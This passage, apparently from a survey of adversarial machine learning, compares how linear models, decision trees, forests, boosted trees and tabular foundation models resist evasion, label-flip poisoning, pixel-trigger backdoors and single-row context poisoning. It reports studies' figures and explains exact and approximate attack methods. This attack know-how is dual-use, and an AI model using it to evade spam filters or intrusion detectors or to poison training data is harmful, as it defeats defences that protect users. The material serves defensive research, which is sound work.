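| 1 | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 9 | (−1, 3) | 2 | 0.28 |

The 9 has the lowest score but the nearest boundary, because its weights differ most from those of the 7.

An attacker who needs the answer "1" has a harder task. A change of length 1 moves the input to (0, 1), where the 1 and the 7 tie at a score of 1, but the 9 scores 3. The chosen class has to outscore all the others, and the nearest input where the 1 does so is just beyond (0, 0), at a distance of 1.41.

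In linear regression, the damage grows with the attacker's budget because there is no boundary to cross. If the budget lets every feature move by up to ε, the attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε·Σ|w| in either direction, where w are the model's weights. With weights of (2, −1) and a budget of 0.1, a prediction of 1 can become anything from 0.7 to 1.3. If a lender approves applicants with a predicted score of at least 1.2, an applicant at 1 needs to change each feature by only about 0.067 (0.2/3).

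### Training a linear model on altered inputs

The most direct reply to evasion is adversarial training, in which the owner trains the model on altered inputs that keep their true labels. For most models, the owner has to search for these inputs during training. For a linear model, the formula above already gives the worst one. With labels of 1 and −1 and a budget of ε per feature, the log loss on the worst altered version of an example is

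ln(1 + exp(−y·z + ε·Σ|w|)).

If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the squared error in linear regression can rise to (|y − ŷ| + ε·Σ|w|)². The worst-case losses for linear and logistic regression both contain Σ|w|, the sum that lasso penalises, so training to minimise either one can also make the model drop features.

Dropping features can make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Suppose a spam filter has one strong feature that is right for 90% of emails, where 1 indicates spam and −1 indicates legitimate mail. It also has 400 weak features that vary independently within each class. Each averages 0.1 for spam and −0.1 for legitimate mail, with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that adds up the weak features classifies 97.7% of emails correctly. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can reverse the weak features' averages, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%.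 The strong feature is still right for 90% of emails, since a change of 0.2 can't turn 1 into −1. Adversarial training against changes of this size gives every weak feature a weight of zero. The resulting filter is 90% accurate with or without the attack, so on unaltered emails it is nearly eight percentage points less accurate than the filter that adds up the weak features.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measured a milder version of this trade-off in small neural networks that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. Adding altered examples to the training data raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 12 percentage points, averaged over a range of attack budgets, but lowered accuracy on clean data by 2–4%.

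### Why a tiny step can change a tree's answer

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of inputs bounded by the tree's thresholds, and the tree gives the same output everywhere inside that box. The gradient there is zero, so an attacker can't use it to choose a change, but the output jumps at the box's edge. If a tree splits on whether capitals make up at least 30% of an email's letters, a spammer whose email has 30.1% may need to change only a few letters to cross the threshold.

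A single tree is easy to attack. For each leaf that gives the desired answer, the attacker finds the point in the leaf's box nearest to the input, then picks the nearest of these points. A forest is harder to attack because its answer depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. The attacker needs a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap and whose outputs add up to the desired answer, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of trees.

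### An exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote this search as an integer program that finds the smallest successful change to an input. It works for random forests and boosted trees because both sum the outputs of their trees.

A small ensemble shows how the program works. The first tree outputs −1 for emails with less than 30% capitals. For other emails, it outputs 1 if they have fewer than three links and 2 if they have more. The second tree outputs −2 for emails with less than 20% capitals and 0.5 for the rest. The model answers "spam" if the sum is above zero. An email with 32% capitals and four links gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The program for this email has the following parts:

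- **Split variables:** p₂₀, p₃₀ and q are 1 if the altered email has less than 20% capitals, less than 30% capitals and fewer than three links, respectively, and 0 otherwise.
- **Leaf variables:** a, b and c stand for the first tree's leaves, with outputs −1, 1 and 2, and d and e for the second tree's, with outputs −2 and 0.5. Each is 1 if the altered email reaches that leaf.
- **Consistency constraints:** p₂₀ ≤ p₃₀, because an email with less than 20% capitals also has less than 30%. The email reaches exactly one leaf per tree, so a + b + c = 1 and d + e = 1. The leaves must also match the splits, so a = p₃₀, b ≤ q, c ≤ 1 − q and d = p₂₀.
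- **Vote constraint:** −a + b + 2c − 2d + 0.5e ≤ 0, so that the model answers "legitimate".

The solver minimises the distance, which here is the percentage points of capitals plus the number of links that the spammer removes. The spammer has to remove two points to get below 30% capitals, another ten to get below 20%, and two links to get below three links. The program therefore minimises 2p₃₀ + 10p₂₀ + 2q. The best solution sets only p₃₀ to 1, so the spammer lowers the capitals to just under 30% and the sum drops to −0.5. Removing two links would give the same distance but leave the sum at 1.5.

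Large ensembles can make this problem very hard. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input, however far from the original, gets a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, such as "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree that splits on the clause's variables. With m clauses, each tree outputs −m at the one leaf where its clause is false and 1 at every other leaf. The outputs sum to m if every clause holds, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. An algorithm that could always find an input with a positive score could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

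Ensembles trained on real data are usually much easier to attack than this worst case. In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The error was 1.5% for logistic regression with either penalty, 0.20% for a random forest of 80 trees, and 0.25% for 1,000 boosted trees. They then measured how much an attacker had to change each of 100 test images that all the models had classified correctly. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures, despite their low error.

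The comparison with the linear models is sound because the solver found the smallest possible change for both kinds of model. The other comparisons are weaker. A support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared to be the hardest model to evade, but Kantchelian and colleagues used approximate searches to attack it and a neural network, and those searches may have missed smaller changes.

### Adversarial boosting

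A model's owner can also train boosted trees on altered inputs, but the exact solver is too slow to produce many of them, so Kantchelian and colleagues devised a faster search that changes one feature at a time. At each step, the search goes through every tree once, lists the leaves that the input could reach if a single feature changed, and makes the change that moves the total score most.

In adversarial boosting, the owner runs this search before adding each new tree. Kantchelian and colleagues altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, added the altered copies with their correct labels, and trained the next tree on the enlarged set. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images. They had to allow trees six levels deep instead of four, but the test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%.

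The hardened model was more robust than the original only under L0, the distance used in training. An attacker had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any other model in the comparison, but this result is based on the best attacks the solver found in an hour, because it could not finish even after a day. Under the other three distances, the hardened model was easier to evade than the original. Training against large changes to a few pixels may therefore make a model more vulnerable to small changes spread across many pixels.

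### Repeated attacks reuse the same features

An attacker who wants to get thousands of emails past a filter has to solve a similar problem for each one. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that successful changes to different inputs tend to alter the same features. On a digit dataset and a set of spam web pages, fewer than 10% of the features were altered in more than 5% of the successful changes.

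One method for attacking tree ensembles first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It then holds fixed the features that rarely changed. The input can no longer reach some of the branches, so the attack has a smaller ensemble to search. Any change that fools the smaller ensemble also fools the full one. If the search fails, an attack may still exist, so the attacker can search the full ensemble for that input.

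Cascioli and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, with up to 10,000 inputs each. On land-cover data, the exact attack on a random forest took 5.6 hours. Restricting which features the attack could change made it 25 times as fast, or about seven times as fast when a full search followed each failure. Across all their tests, the speed-up averaged 7.7 times. The restricted search missed an average of 6.4% of the attacks that the full search found, although it varied only about a fifth of the features.

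Forests generally took more computing time to attack than models trained with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. The land-cover attack on XGBoost, for example, took under eight minutes. But a forest that takes longer to attack may still be fooled by a smaller change to the input.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A weak attack can make a tree ensemble look robust. Rajhans and Khawarev compared three black-box attacks on random forests and XGBoost:

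- **ZOO** estimates a gradient by changing each feature slightly and observing how the model's loss changes.
- **HopSkipJump** sees only the predicted class and looks for the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between inputs on either side of it.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.

The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

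| Data | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | Random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Phishing pages | XGBoost | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| Network traffic | Random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| Network traffic | XGBoost | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |

An evaluator who used only ZOO would conclude that XGBoost was almost immune on the phishing data. ZOO's small test steps usually stay inside one box, where the loss doesn't change. Its estimated gradient is therefore close to zero, and the attack moves the input in a roughly random direction. Giving ZOO more queries did not help against XGBoost there.

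The exact figures are less certain than this pattern. Most come from single runs on 300 test examples, or 120 for HopSkipJump. The attacks also had different numbers of queries, and the attacker could change every feature freely, including some that nobody could change in real network traffic.

Rajhans and Khawarev then retrained the models with altered examples from Square Attack equal in number to 25% of the original training set. For XGBoost on phishing pages, average accuracy under the same attack rose from 37% to 76%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The forest on phishing pages got slightly worse under attack. On network traffic, the forest's average accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 34%, but it still classified only 7% of inputs correctly at the largest attack budget.

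### Splits that allow for an attacker

An owner can also change how the tree chooses its splits instead of adding altered examples. Suppose a training set has ten spam and ten legitimate emails. Feature A separates them perfectly, but every value lies within 0.05 of the threshold. Feature B puts nine of the ten emails in each class on the correct side, and every value is at least 1 away from the threshold. Ordinary training chooses A because its information gain is 1, compared with 0.53 for B. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.1 can then push every email to the wrong side. Robust training evaluates each split under this attack and therefore chooses B, which stays 90% accurate under attack but is 10 percentage points less accurate than A when there is no attack.

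A tree trained to anticipate the attacker at each split can still be vulnerable, because a later split can make a different attack more effective. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a regression tree trained on seven examples labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An attacker who can move one feature by up to 1 can push only the example labelled 0 across the first threshold.

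| Tree | Outputs of the leaves | Total squared error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first split | −1 and 2 | 5.00 |
| First split that allows for the attack | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.70 |
| Second split added without a constraint | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Second split added with TREANT's constraint | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3.00 |

The first split assumes that the attacker moves the 0 to the right, where the output of 1.6 is further from the true label than −1.5 is. The second split divides the right-hand side and would normally give the 0 an output of 1. The attacker would then cause more error by leaving the 0 on the left, so the new split would increase the worst-case error. TREANT requires the loss on the right to stay at least as high as on the left, which forces the new leaf's output up to 1.5. The attacker's old plan remains optimal, so the learner's estimate of the damage stays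 correct.

TREANT also describes the attacker with rules that each use part of a budget, instead of a single distance. In the census data, for example, a person can understate their education by one level for 20 units of budget, or add up to four working hours a week for 100. The rules can treat increases and decreases differently, and the attacker can't change features that have no rule.

Calzavara and colleagues compared a forest of TREANT trees with adversarial boosting and with Robust Trees, which considers only four representative attacks at each split. The next table shows each method's accuracy against the strongest attacker they tested, when trained to resist that attacker. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

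| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust Trees | TREANT | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 78.8% | 74.4% | 84.2% | 75% |
| Wine quality | 67.7% | 56.8% | 72.8% | 63% |
| Credit card default | 77.7% | 75.9% | 80.9% | 78% |

TREANT was the most accurate on all three datasets, and Calzavara and colleagues describe its loss of accuracy on clean data as slight. On the credit data, however, it did only about three percentage points better than a model that didn't use its inputs.

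Later learners are much faster. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares several of them on six datasets. GROOT is a robust splitting rule that takes constant time per candidate split, and Robust Boost is a robust form of boosting. The table shows median accuracy before and after an exact attack that could change every feature by a small amount chosen for each dataset.

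| Dataset | Plain forest | GROOT forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 77% → 10% | 77% → 76% | 78% → 78% |
| Malware | 58% → 41% | 59% → 58% | 60% → 60% |
| Radar signals | 92% → 83% | 94% → 92% | 92% → 90% |
| German credit | 73% → 70% | 70% → 69% | 73% → 72% |
| Wine | 97% → 86% | 97% → 86% | 94% → 83% |
| Census income | 85% → 84% | 85% → 84% | 85% → 85% |

GROOT reduced clean accuracy by at most three percentage points, and on most datasets there was no reduction. But these budgets were small. Gerlach and colleagues chose each one to fool a plain forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. They don't explain why the plain forest's accuracy fell by so much more than that on the fraud data in the main test.

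The results also give little information about errors in each class. A model that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust, and Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models gained robustness by mostly predicting the majority class. Accuracy alone cannot rule this out for Robust Boost, whose accuracy on the fraud and malware data was the same with and without the attack.

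On the fraud data, a plain forest took 0.3 seconds to train, GROOT took 2.5 seconds and Robust Boost took 47 minutes. TREANT generally could not finish within the 48-hour limit on the larger datasets. On the three smaller datasets, it took 9 to 48 minutes to train and was less accurate under attack than GROOT.

### What an attacker can change in a table

An attacker can usually make small changes to any pixel in an image, but has less freedom with the columns of a table. The small spam filter from earlier has weights of 1.5 for "prize" and −1 for "meeting", and the spammer's email contains two "prizes". The nearest point on the boundary has 0.85 "prizes" and 0.77 "meetings", at a Euclidean distance of 1.39, but an email can't contain fractions of a word. With whole words, the spammer can replace one "prize" with "meeting", at a distance of 1.41. If the spammer must keep the original text,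 the email needs three added "meetings", as before, at a distance of 3. Requiring whole words therefore barely changes the distance in this example, while keeping the original text roughly doubles it.

When a category is represented by several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of them must also be 1. Kantchelian and colleagues' program can enforce this with an extra constraint that exactly K − 1 of the K columns are below 0.5.

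*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied limits of this kind to detectors that classify network connections as attacks or harmless traffic. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the number and size of the packets they sent, but not the victim's replies or the protocol fields. Whole-number features had to stay whole, and each mean had to stay between its minimum and maximum. At the main budget, the attacker could roughly double or halve a typical feature.

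In each of five runs, Zaro applied an exact search, based on Kantchelian and colleagues' program, to up to 200 connections of each attack type. At this budget, the search proved that at least 99.8% of the attacks could not be hidden from a random forest by any permitted change, and that nearly all could not be hidden from XGBoost. With a budget that allowed a typical feature to change fivefold, the proven shares were still at least 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost.

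These results look very different from the collapse that Rajhans and Khawarev measured on network traffic, but comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the limits because they also used different datasets and budget scales. In addition, Zaro set the detectors to raise an alarm on 1% of harmless traffic and counted only missed attacks. Zaro suggests that many splits may use features the attacker can't change, but hasn't tested this.

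Links between features also restrict the attacker. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such links and found that 74% to 93% of the altered connections broke a given link on average, depending on the attack and the budget. But when Zaro recalculated the linked features after every step of the approximate attacks, the results for the tree ensembles hardly changed. The exact search did not enforce these links, but its proofs still hold because adding a restriction can only reduce the attacker's options.

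The proofs hold only if the attacker stays within the budget. An intruder who can't disguise a known type of attack may use one that wasn't in the detector's training data. When Zaro left one attack type at a time out of the training data, the random forest detected an average of 76% of attacks of the missing type and XGBoost 40%. XGBoost detected only 4% of password-guessing attacks when that type was left out, although it was almost impossible to evade with small changes to attack types it was trained on.

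## Which of these algorithms is the most vulnerable?

Which of these algorithms is the most vulnerable depends on the attack. In most comparisons, a random forest loses less accuracy than a linear model when an attacker flips labels at random. But an attacker can change almost any chosen prediction of a forest by planting one training example, which rarely works against logistic regression. The ranking also depends on the data and on settings such as tree depth, and some comparisons use a strong attack on one model and a weak attack on another.

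### Random label flips

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a forest of 100 trees on 8,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Both datasets have ten classes. Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, so the poisoning rate is the share of false labels.

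With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy on the digits, the support vector machine 4.95 and the forest 0.75. On the clothing images, the losses were 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points. Macro-F1 fell by almost the same amounts, so the damage was not confined to a few classes.

The forest's losses are too small to measure reliably. The test set had 2,000 images, so 0.75 points is 15 images and 0.2 points is four. On the clothing images, the forest lost less at a rate of 20% than at 5%, and Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed. But logistic regression's loss of 141 images on the digits is far too large to be chance.

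Logistic regression has 784 weights and a bias for each of the ten classes, or 7,850 parameters, for only 8,000 training images. It can therefore adjust its boundaries to fit individual false labels, and these adjustments also affect how it classifies other images. In a forest, a scattered false label affects only a small region, where other trees often outvote the affected ones.

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports the same pattern. It compares the same three types of model on up to 15,000 training examples, averaging over three random seeds. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, the forest lost 0.21 points of accuracy on the digits and logistic regression lost 3.90. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the forest lost 0.52 points and logistic regression lost 8.85. These losses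 are calculated from the accuracies in the preprint. Its separate column of changes lists smaller losses for logistic regression, 3.74 and 8.01, and the preprint does not explain the mismatch.

A single decision tree is much more fragile than a forest, as Paracha, Arshad and colleagues found in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, a March 2024 manuscript from Birmingham City University. They flipped labels at random in four two-class datasets used to detect network intrusions and Android botnets. With 10% of labels flipped, the single tree lost 9.7 to 16.4 points, the forest 2.4 to 6.0, and a nearest-neighbour classifier 2.1 to 2.7.

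The tree raised more false alarms than the forest and missed more malicious traffic. On CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic, the adversarial attack raised the share of harmless traffic that the tree flagged from 0.2% to 16.7% and lowered the share of malicious traffic that it caught from 99.7% to 83.5%. After the attack, the forest flagged 2.8% of the harmless traffic and caught 94.3% of the malicious traffic.

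Two inconsistencies weaken this study. The results for a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier are identical on all four datasets, before and after the attack, which is almost certainly a mistake. Also, on one dataset, the tree's loss at a 15% rate in the abstract is smaller than its loss at a 10% rate in the appendix.

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about forests. They trained ten types of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, and randomly flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family. The forest's accuracy started at about 98% and fell almost steadily as the share of flipped labels rose to 60%. They rated it the least robust model. A support vector machine's accuracy started at about 96% and hardly changed until they had flipped more than 60% of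 the labels.

With seven classes and evenly spread false labels, the true class remains the most common label as long as fewer than 86% of the labels are flipped, so a model that averages over enough examples can still identify it. Bhargava and Stamp show their results as curves without exact figures. One passage in their paper describes flipping the test labels, although the rest describes flipping the training labels.

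Boosted trees gave mixed results in the same experiment. A standard gradient boosting machine was nearly as robust as the support vector machine, but XGBoost and LightGBM, two faster versions of the method, were only slightly more robust than the forest. Bhargava and Stamp do not explain the difference. Tree depth may be part of the reason, because the usual default settings allow deeper trees in XGBoost and LightGBM.

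Earlier malware studies do not show which algorithm is the most vulnerable. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, flipped 10% and 20% of the labels in each class for eight types of detector. Paracha and colleagues quote that paper's accuracies as 96.5% for both a single tree and a forest, 87.4% for nearest neighbours and 78.6% for a support vector machine. They don't give the flip rate or the clean accuracies, so these figures don't show how much accuracy any of the models lost.

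### Flips of confidently classified examples

The forest's advantage shrinks or disappears if the attacker chooses which labels to flip. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* describes a second attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model and gives wrong labels to the training examples that the surrogate classifies most confidently. The preprint calls this attack targeted, but it is indiscriminate in the usual sense because it is meant to lower overall accuracy.

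At a rate of 10%, the forest lost 3.91 points on the digits and 13.68 on the news articles under this attack. The most confidently classified examples are often typical members of their class and resemble one another, so their false labels can form a local majority. The trees in this forest could have at most ten levels of splits, which probably left many articles in some leaves, and large leaves help an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The preprint suggests instead that the false labels changed early splits, but it tests neither explanation.

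Logistic regression lost less on the news articles under this attack (7.56 points) than under random flips (8.85). This can happen because the most confidently classified examples do not always move the weights most.

The table compares accuracy losses from three of the studies. The loss in percentage points is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy after the attack. The relative loss is that difference divided by the clean accuracy. Rates are shares of all training labels.

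| Study | Data | Labels flipped | Model compared with forest | Its loss, points | Its relative loss | Forest's loss, points | Forest's relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | Digits, 8,000 training examples, 10 classes | 10%, random | Logistic regression | 4.15 | 4.6% | 0.35 | 0.4% |
| | Same | 20%, random | Logistic regression | 7.05 | 7.8% | 0.75 | 0.8% |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | Digits, up to 15,000 training examples, 10 classes | 10%, random | Logistic regression | 3.90 | 4.3% | 0.21 | 0.2% |
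| | Same | 10%, confident examples | Logistic regression | 6.90 | 7.6% | 3.91 | 4.1% |
| | News, up to 15,000 training examples, 4 classes | 10%, random | Logistic regression | 8.85 | 10.0% | 0.52 | 0.7% |
| | Same | 10%, confident examples | Logistic regression | 7.56 | 8.6% | 13.68 | 17.8% |
| Paracha and colleagues | Botnet traffic, 92,212 records, 2 classes | 10%, random | Single tree | 16.38 | 16.4% | 3.86 | 3.9% |
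| | Same | 10%, random | Nearest neighbours | 2.69 | 2.8% | 3.86 | 3.9% |

The forest lost less than logistic regression in five of the six rows that compare them, but nearly twice as much in the sixth. Timber's chosen label flips also did far more damage to a forest trained on spam emails than random flips did.

### Why the results conflict

The number of classes affects how many random flips a model can tolerate. Suppose an attacker has flipped 20% of the labels at random, and a model takes a majority vote among the five training examples most similar to an input. If all five truly belong to the same class and there are two classes, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. With ten classes, the false labels are usually split among several wrong classes, and the vote is wrong only about 1.4% of the time if ties are broken at random. This may be one reason forests lost more on the two-class intrusion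 data than on the digits.

Unequal class sizes complicate this. In Bhargava and Stamp's data, the largest malware family has 4,360 samples and the smallest has 53. If an attacker relabels 10% of the largest family's samples and spreads them evenly over the other six families, the smallest family gains about 73 mislabelled samples, more than its 53 real ones. A model can still recognise that family if its real samples look different enough from the mislabelled ones, but precision is likely to fall.

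Settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Paracha and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that vote in a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the Android data, with 25% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 69.3% with three neighbours, but only from 96.7% to 88.7% with 15. This difference of about 20 points is larger than any between algorithms in the table. Limiting a tree's depth or setting a minimum leaf size has a similar effect, because each prediction then depends on more training examples.

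For logistic regression, the corresponding setting is the strength of the penalty on the weights. The model that lost 8.85 points on the news articles had about 20,000 weights (5,000 words for each of four topics), at most 15,000 training examples, and a penalty a fifth as strong as the common default. A stronger penalty would make it harder for the model to fit isolated false labels, but it can also lower accuracy on clean data.

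Accuracy before an attack can change which model an owner should prefer. On the news articles, logistic regression started at 88.4% and the forest at 76.8%. After the attack on confidently classified examples, logistic regression was still 80.8% accurate, better than the forest before any attack. On the digits, the forest was more accurate both before and after that attack. The preprint recommends linear models for systems whose training labels an attacker may corrupt, but its results on the digits contradict this.

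Accuracy before any attack also varies between experiments with the same type of model. A linear support vector machine classified 84.0% of the digits correctly in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment and 90.5% in the July preprint. The 6.5-point gap is larger than any drop in the support vector machine's accuracy that flipped labels caused on the digits in either study. It may come from differences in training sets, scaling and penalties.

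One study used one random seed and the other used three, so neither can measure small differences precisely. The July preprint uses many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and describes its significance results as exploratory. The large gaps, such as 0.52 against 13.68 points for the forest, are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may depend on the dataset and settings.

### Backdoors

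Khan and Abusaqer also tested whether the three models could learn a backdoor. They put a white 3 × 3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and labelled these images as class 0. They then added the square to test images from the other nine classes and counted how many each model assigned to class 0. The table shows the range over the three poisoning rates.

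| Model | Attack success, digits | Attack success, clothing | Largest loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6–98.9% | 96.7–98.8% | 0.95 points |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.6% | 99.3–99.5% | 3.30 points |
| Random forest | 100% | 99.2–100% | 0.70 points |

The forest resisted random label flips best, but it learned the backdoor at least as well as the linear models did. Random flips give contradictory labels to similar images, and averaging over many examples can cancel them out. A backdoor consistently links one pattern to one label, so a model that is good at finding patterns learns it too.

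In the linear models, the trigger works through the weights on a few pixels. Khan and Abusaqer rescaled each pixel by its standard deviation. If a corner pixel is white in 5% of the training images and black in the rest, its standard deviation is 0.22, so turning it from black to white changes the rescaled value by 4.6. With nine such pixels, a weight of just 0.25 on each raises the score for class 0 by about 10.

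A forest can isolate the poisoned images with a single split on one of the nine trigger pixels. It usually considers only 28 of the 784 pixels at each split, so the chance that these include at least one trigger pixel is about 28%. Over ten splits, the chance rises to about 96%. Once a branch contains mostly pictures of 7s, some of them falsely labelled "0", a trigger pixel is likely to separate the false labels better than any other pixel.

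The attack almost always worked, even at the lowest poisoning rate of 5% (400 images), so this experiment doesn't show which model is easiest to backdoor. The trigger was also easy to learn, since it was bright and always in the same place. A comparison of the models at much lower rates, where the attack starts to fail, could reveal differences between them.

### Evasion

The July preprint also measures evasion. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker changes every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the model's loss. For a linear model with two classes, this is the best possible attack under that budget. The preprint applies FGSM directly to the two linear models. Because the forest has no useful gradient, the preprint calculates the changes on a separate logistic regression and tests the altered images on the forest.

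The table shows accuracy on the digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, direct attack | 91.3% | 85.6% | 77.7% | 34.8% | 2.6% |
| Linear support vector machine, direct attack | 90.5% | 75.8% | 54.3% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Random forest, surrogate attack | 94.3% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 41.6% | 28.8% |

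The attacks on the forest and on logistic regression are not comparable, although the forest appears far safer at ε = 0.1. Suppose the forest relies heavily on a pixel to which the surrogate gives almost no weight. FGSM still changes that pixel by the full budget, but the direction depends on the sign of a nearly meaningless weight, so the change is about as likely to hurt the attacker as to help. The forest's 28.8% is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, because an attack designed for the forest might do much more damage. In Kantchelian and colleagues' exact comparison on the digits 2 and 6, tree ensembles were easier to evade than linear models.

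An upper bound can still show that a model is weak. At ε = 0.01 and 0.02, the forest did worse than logistic regression even though the attack was designed for a different model, and a better attack on the forest could only widen that gap.

A likely reason is that most background pixels in the digit images are exactly zero. A tree can place a threshold of about 0.002 between zero and the next possible value, so a change of 0.01 moves a background pixel across it. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs whose pixel values vary more, the same budget lowered the forest's accuracy only from 41.1% to 40.3%, while the direct attack lowered logistic regression's from 35.6% to 0.2%. The surrogate's changes may have pointed in the wrong directions for the forest, so this contrast doesn't show that forests are safe on photographs.

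The strength of the attack is also uncertain for the support vector machine. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps within the same budget and is normally at least as strong as FGSM. Here the support vector machine was slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, for example 14.3% compared with 10.7% at ε = 0.05. The preprint attributes this to vanishing gradients. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

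The July preprint also measured how often a surrogate built by querying a model gave the same answer as the original. On the news articles, after 10,000 queries chosen to be informative, the surrogate agreed with logistic regression 95.1% of the time but with the forest 52.3%. On the digits, the forest was as easy to copy as logistic regression, with 96.8% agreement compared with 96.2%.

### One planted example

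The algorithms differ most clearly when an attacker wants to change a single prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, preprint, November 2026) compares three classical models with two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables, mostly synthetic. To classify a new row, it reads a set of labelled rows as context and predicts the missing label without further training.

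The attacker knows the features of the row whose prediction they want to change. They overwrite one to five randomly chosen training or context rows with exact copies of those features, each with the wrong label. Alparslan tested this on 30 two-class datasets with between 432 and 2,400 labelled rows, so one copy is at most 0.23% of the rows and five are at most 1.2%. The classical models, which Alparslan retrained for every attack, were a forest, logistic regression and CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees.

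The table shows how many of the initially correct predictions became wrong, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The forest's result matches the sampling arithmetic. Each tree grew until every leaf contained only one class, so the roughly 63% of trees that received the false copy could outvote the rest. With one copy, the attack failed on only 16 target rows, all of which already had an identical row with the correct label in the training set. Small leaves keep a scattered false label from affecting other inputs, but they also let it determine the prediction at its own position.

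Logistic regression uses the same weights for every input, so one false copy among hundreds or thousands of rows has little influence. It typically changed the probability of the wrong label by only 0.003. But this protection depends on enough true examples of each class. In a dataset of credit card payments, the training rows contained only four real cases of fraud, and five false copies changed 56% of the targeted predictions. Logistic regression was also less accurate than the other models to begin with.

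CatBoost falls between the forest and logistic regression in vulnerability. Its trees have only six levels by default, so a false label often shares a leaf with true ones, and a penalty on large leaf outputs also limits its effect. CatBoost's vulnerability depends heavily on the data. On the wilt dataset, one copy changed 73% of CatBoost's targeted predictions but almost none of the foundation models'. On electricity data, one copy changed 10% of CatBoost's targeted predictions and 87% of TabPFN's.

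TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of the context rows, and Alparslan measured the weights directly. When one false copy changed a prediction, it received 31% of the total weight on average, too little to decide the vote alone. But the share held by genuine rows of the wrong class rose from 11% to 45%, so the copy worked mainly by increasing the weight of those rows.

In a control test where the identical copies carried the correct label, only one correct prediction became wrong across both foundation models, and none did for the classical models. The damage therefore came from the false label, not from replacing a random row. The attack barely changed the foundation models' performance on other rows.

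These percentages do not give a general ranking of the models on tabular data, because Alparslan chose datasets on which both foundation models perform well and ran every model with its default settings. A forest with larger leaves might resist a single copy much better.

Attacks can also take effect sooner on foundation models than on classical ones. A false row affects a forest or a logistic regression only after the owner retrains the model. A foundation model that reads its context from a live database can use the false row for its next prediction, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards.

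## Which defences work, and what do they guarantee?

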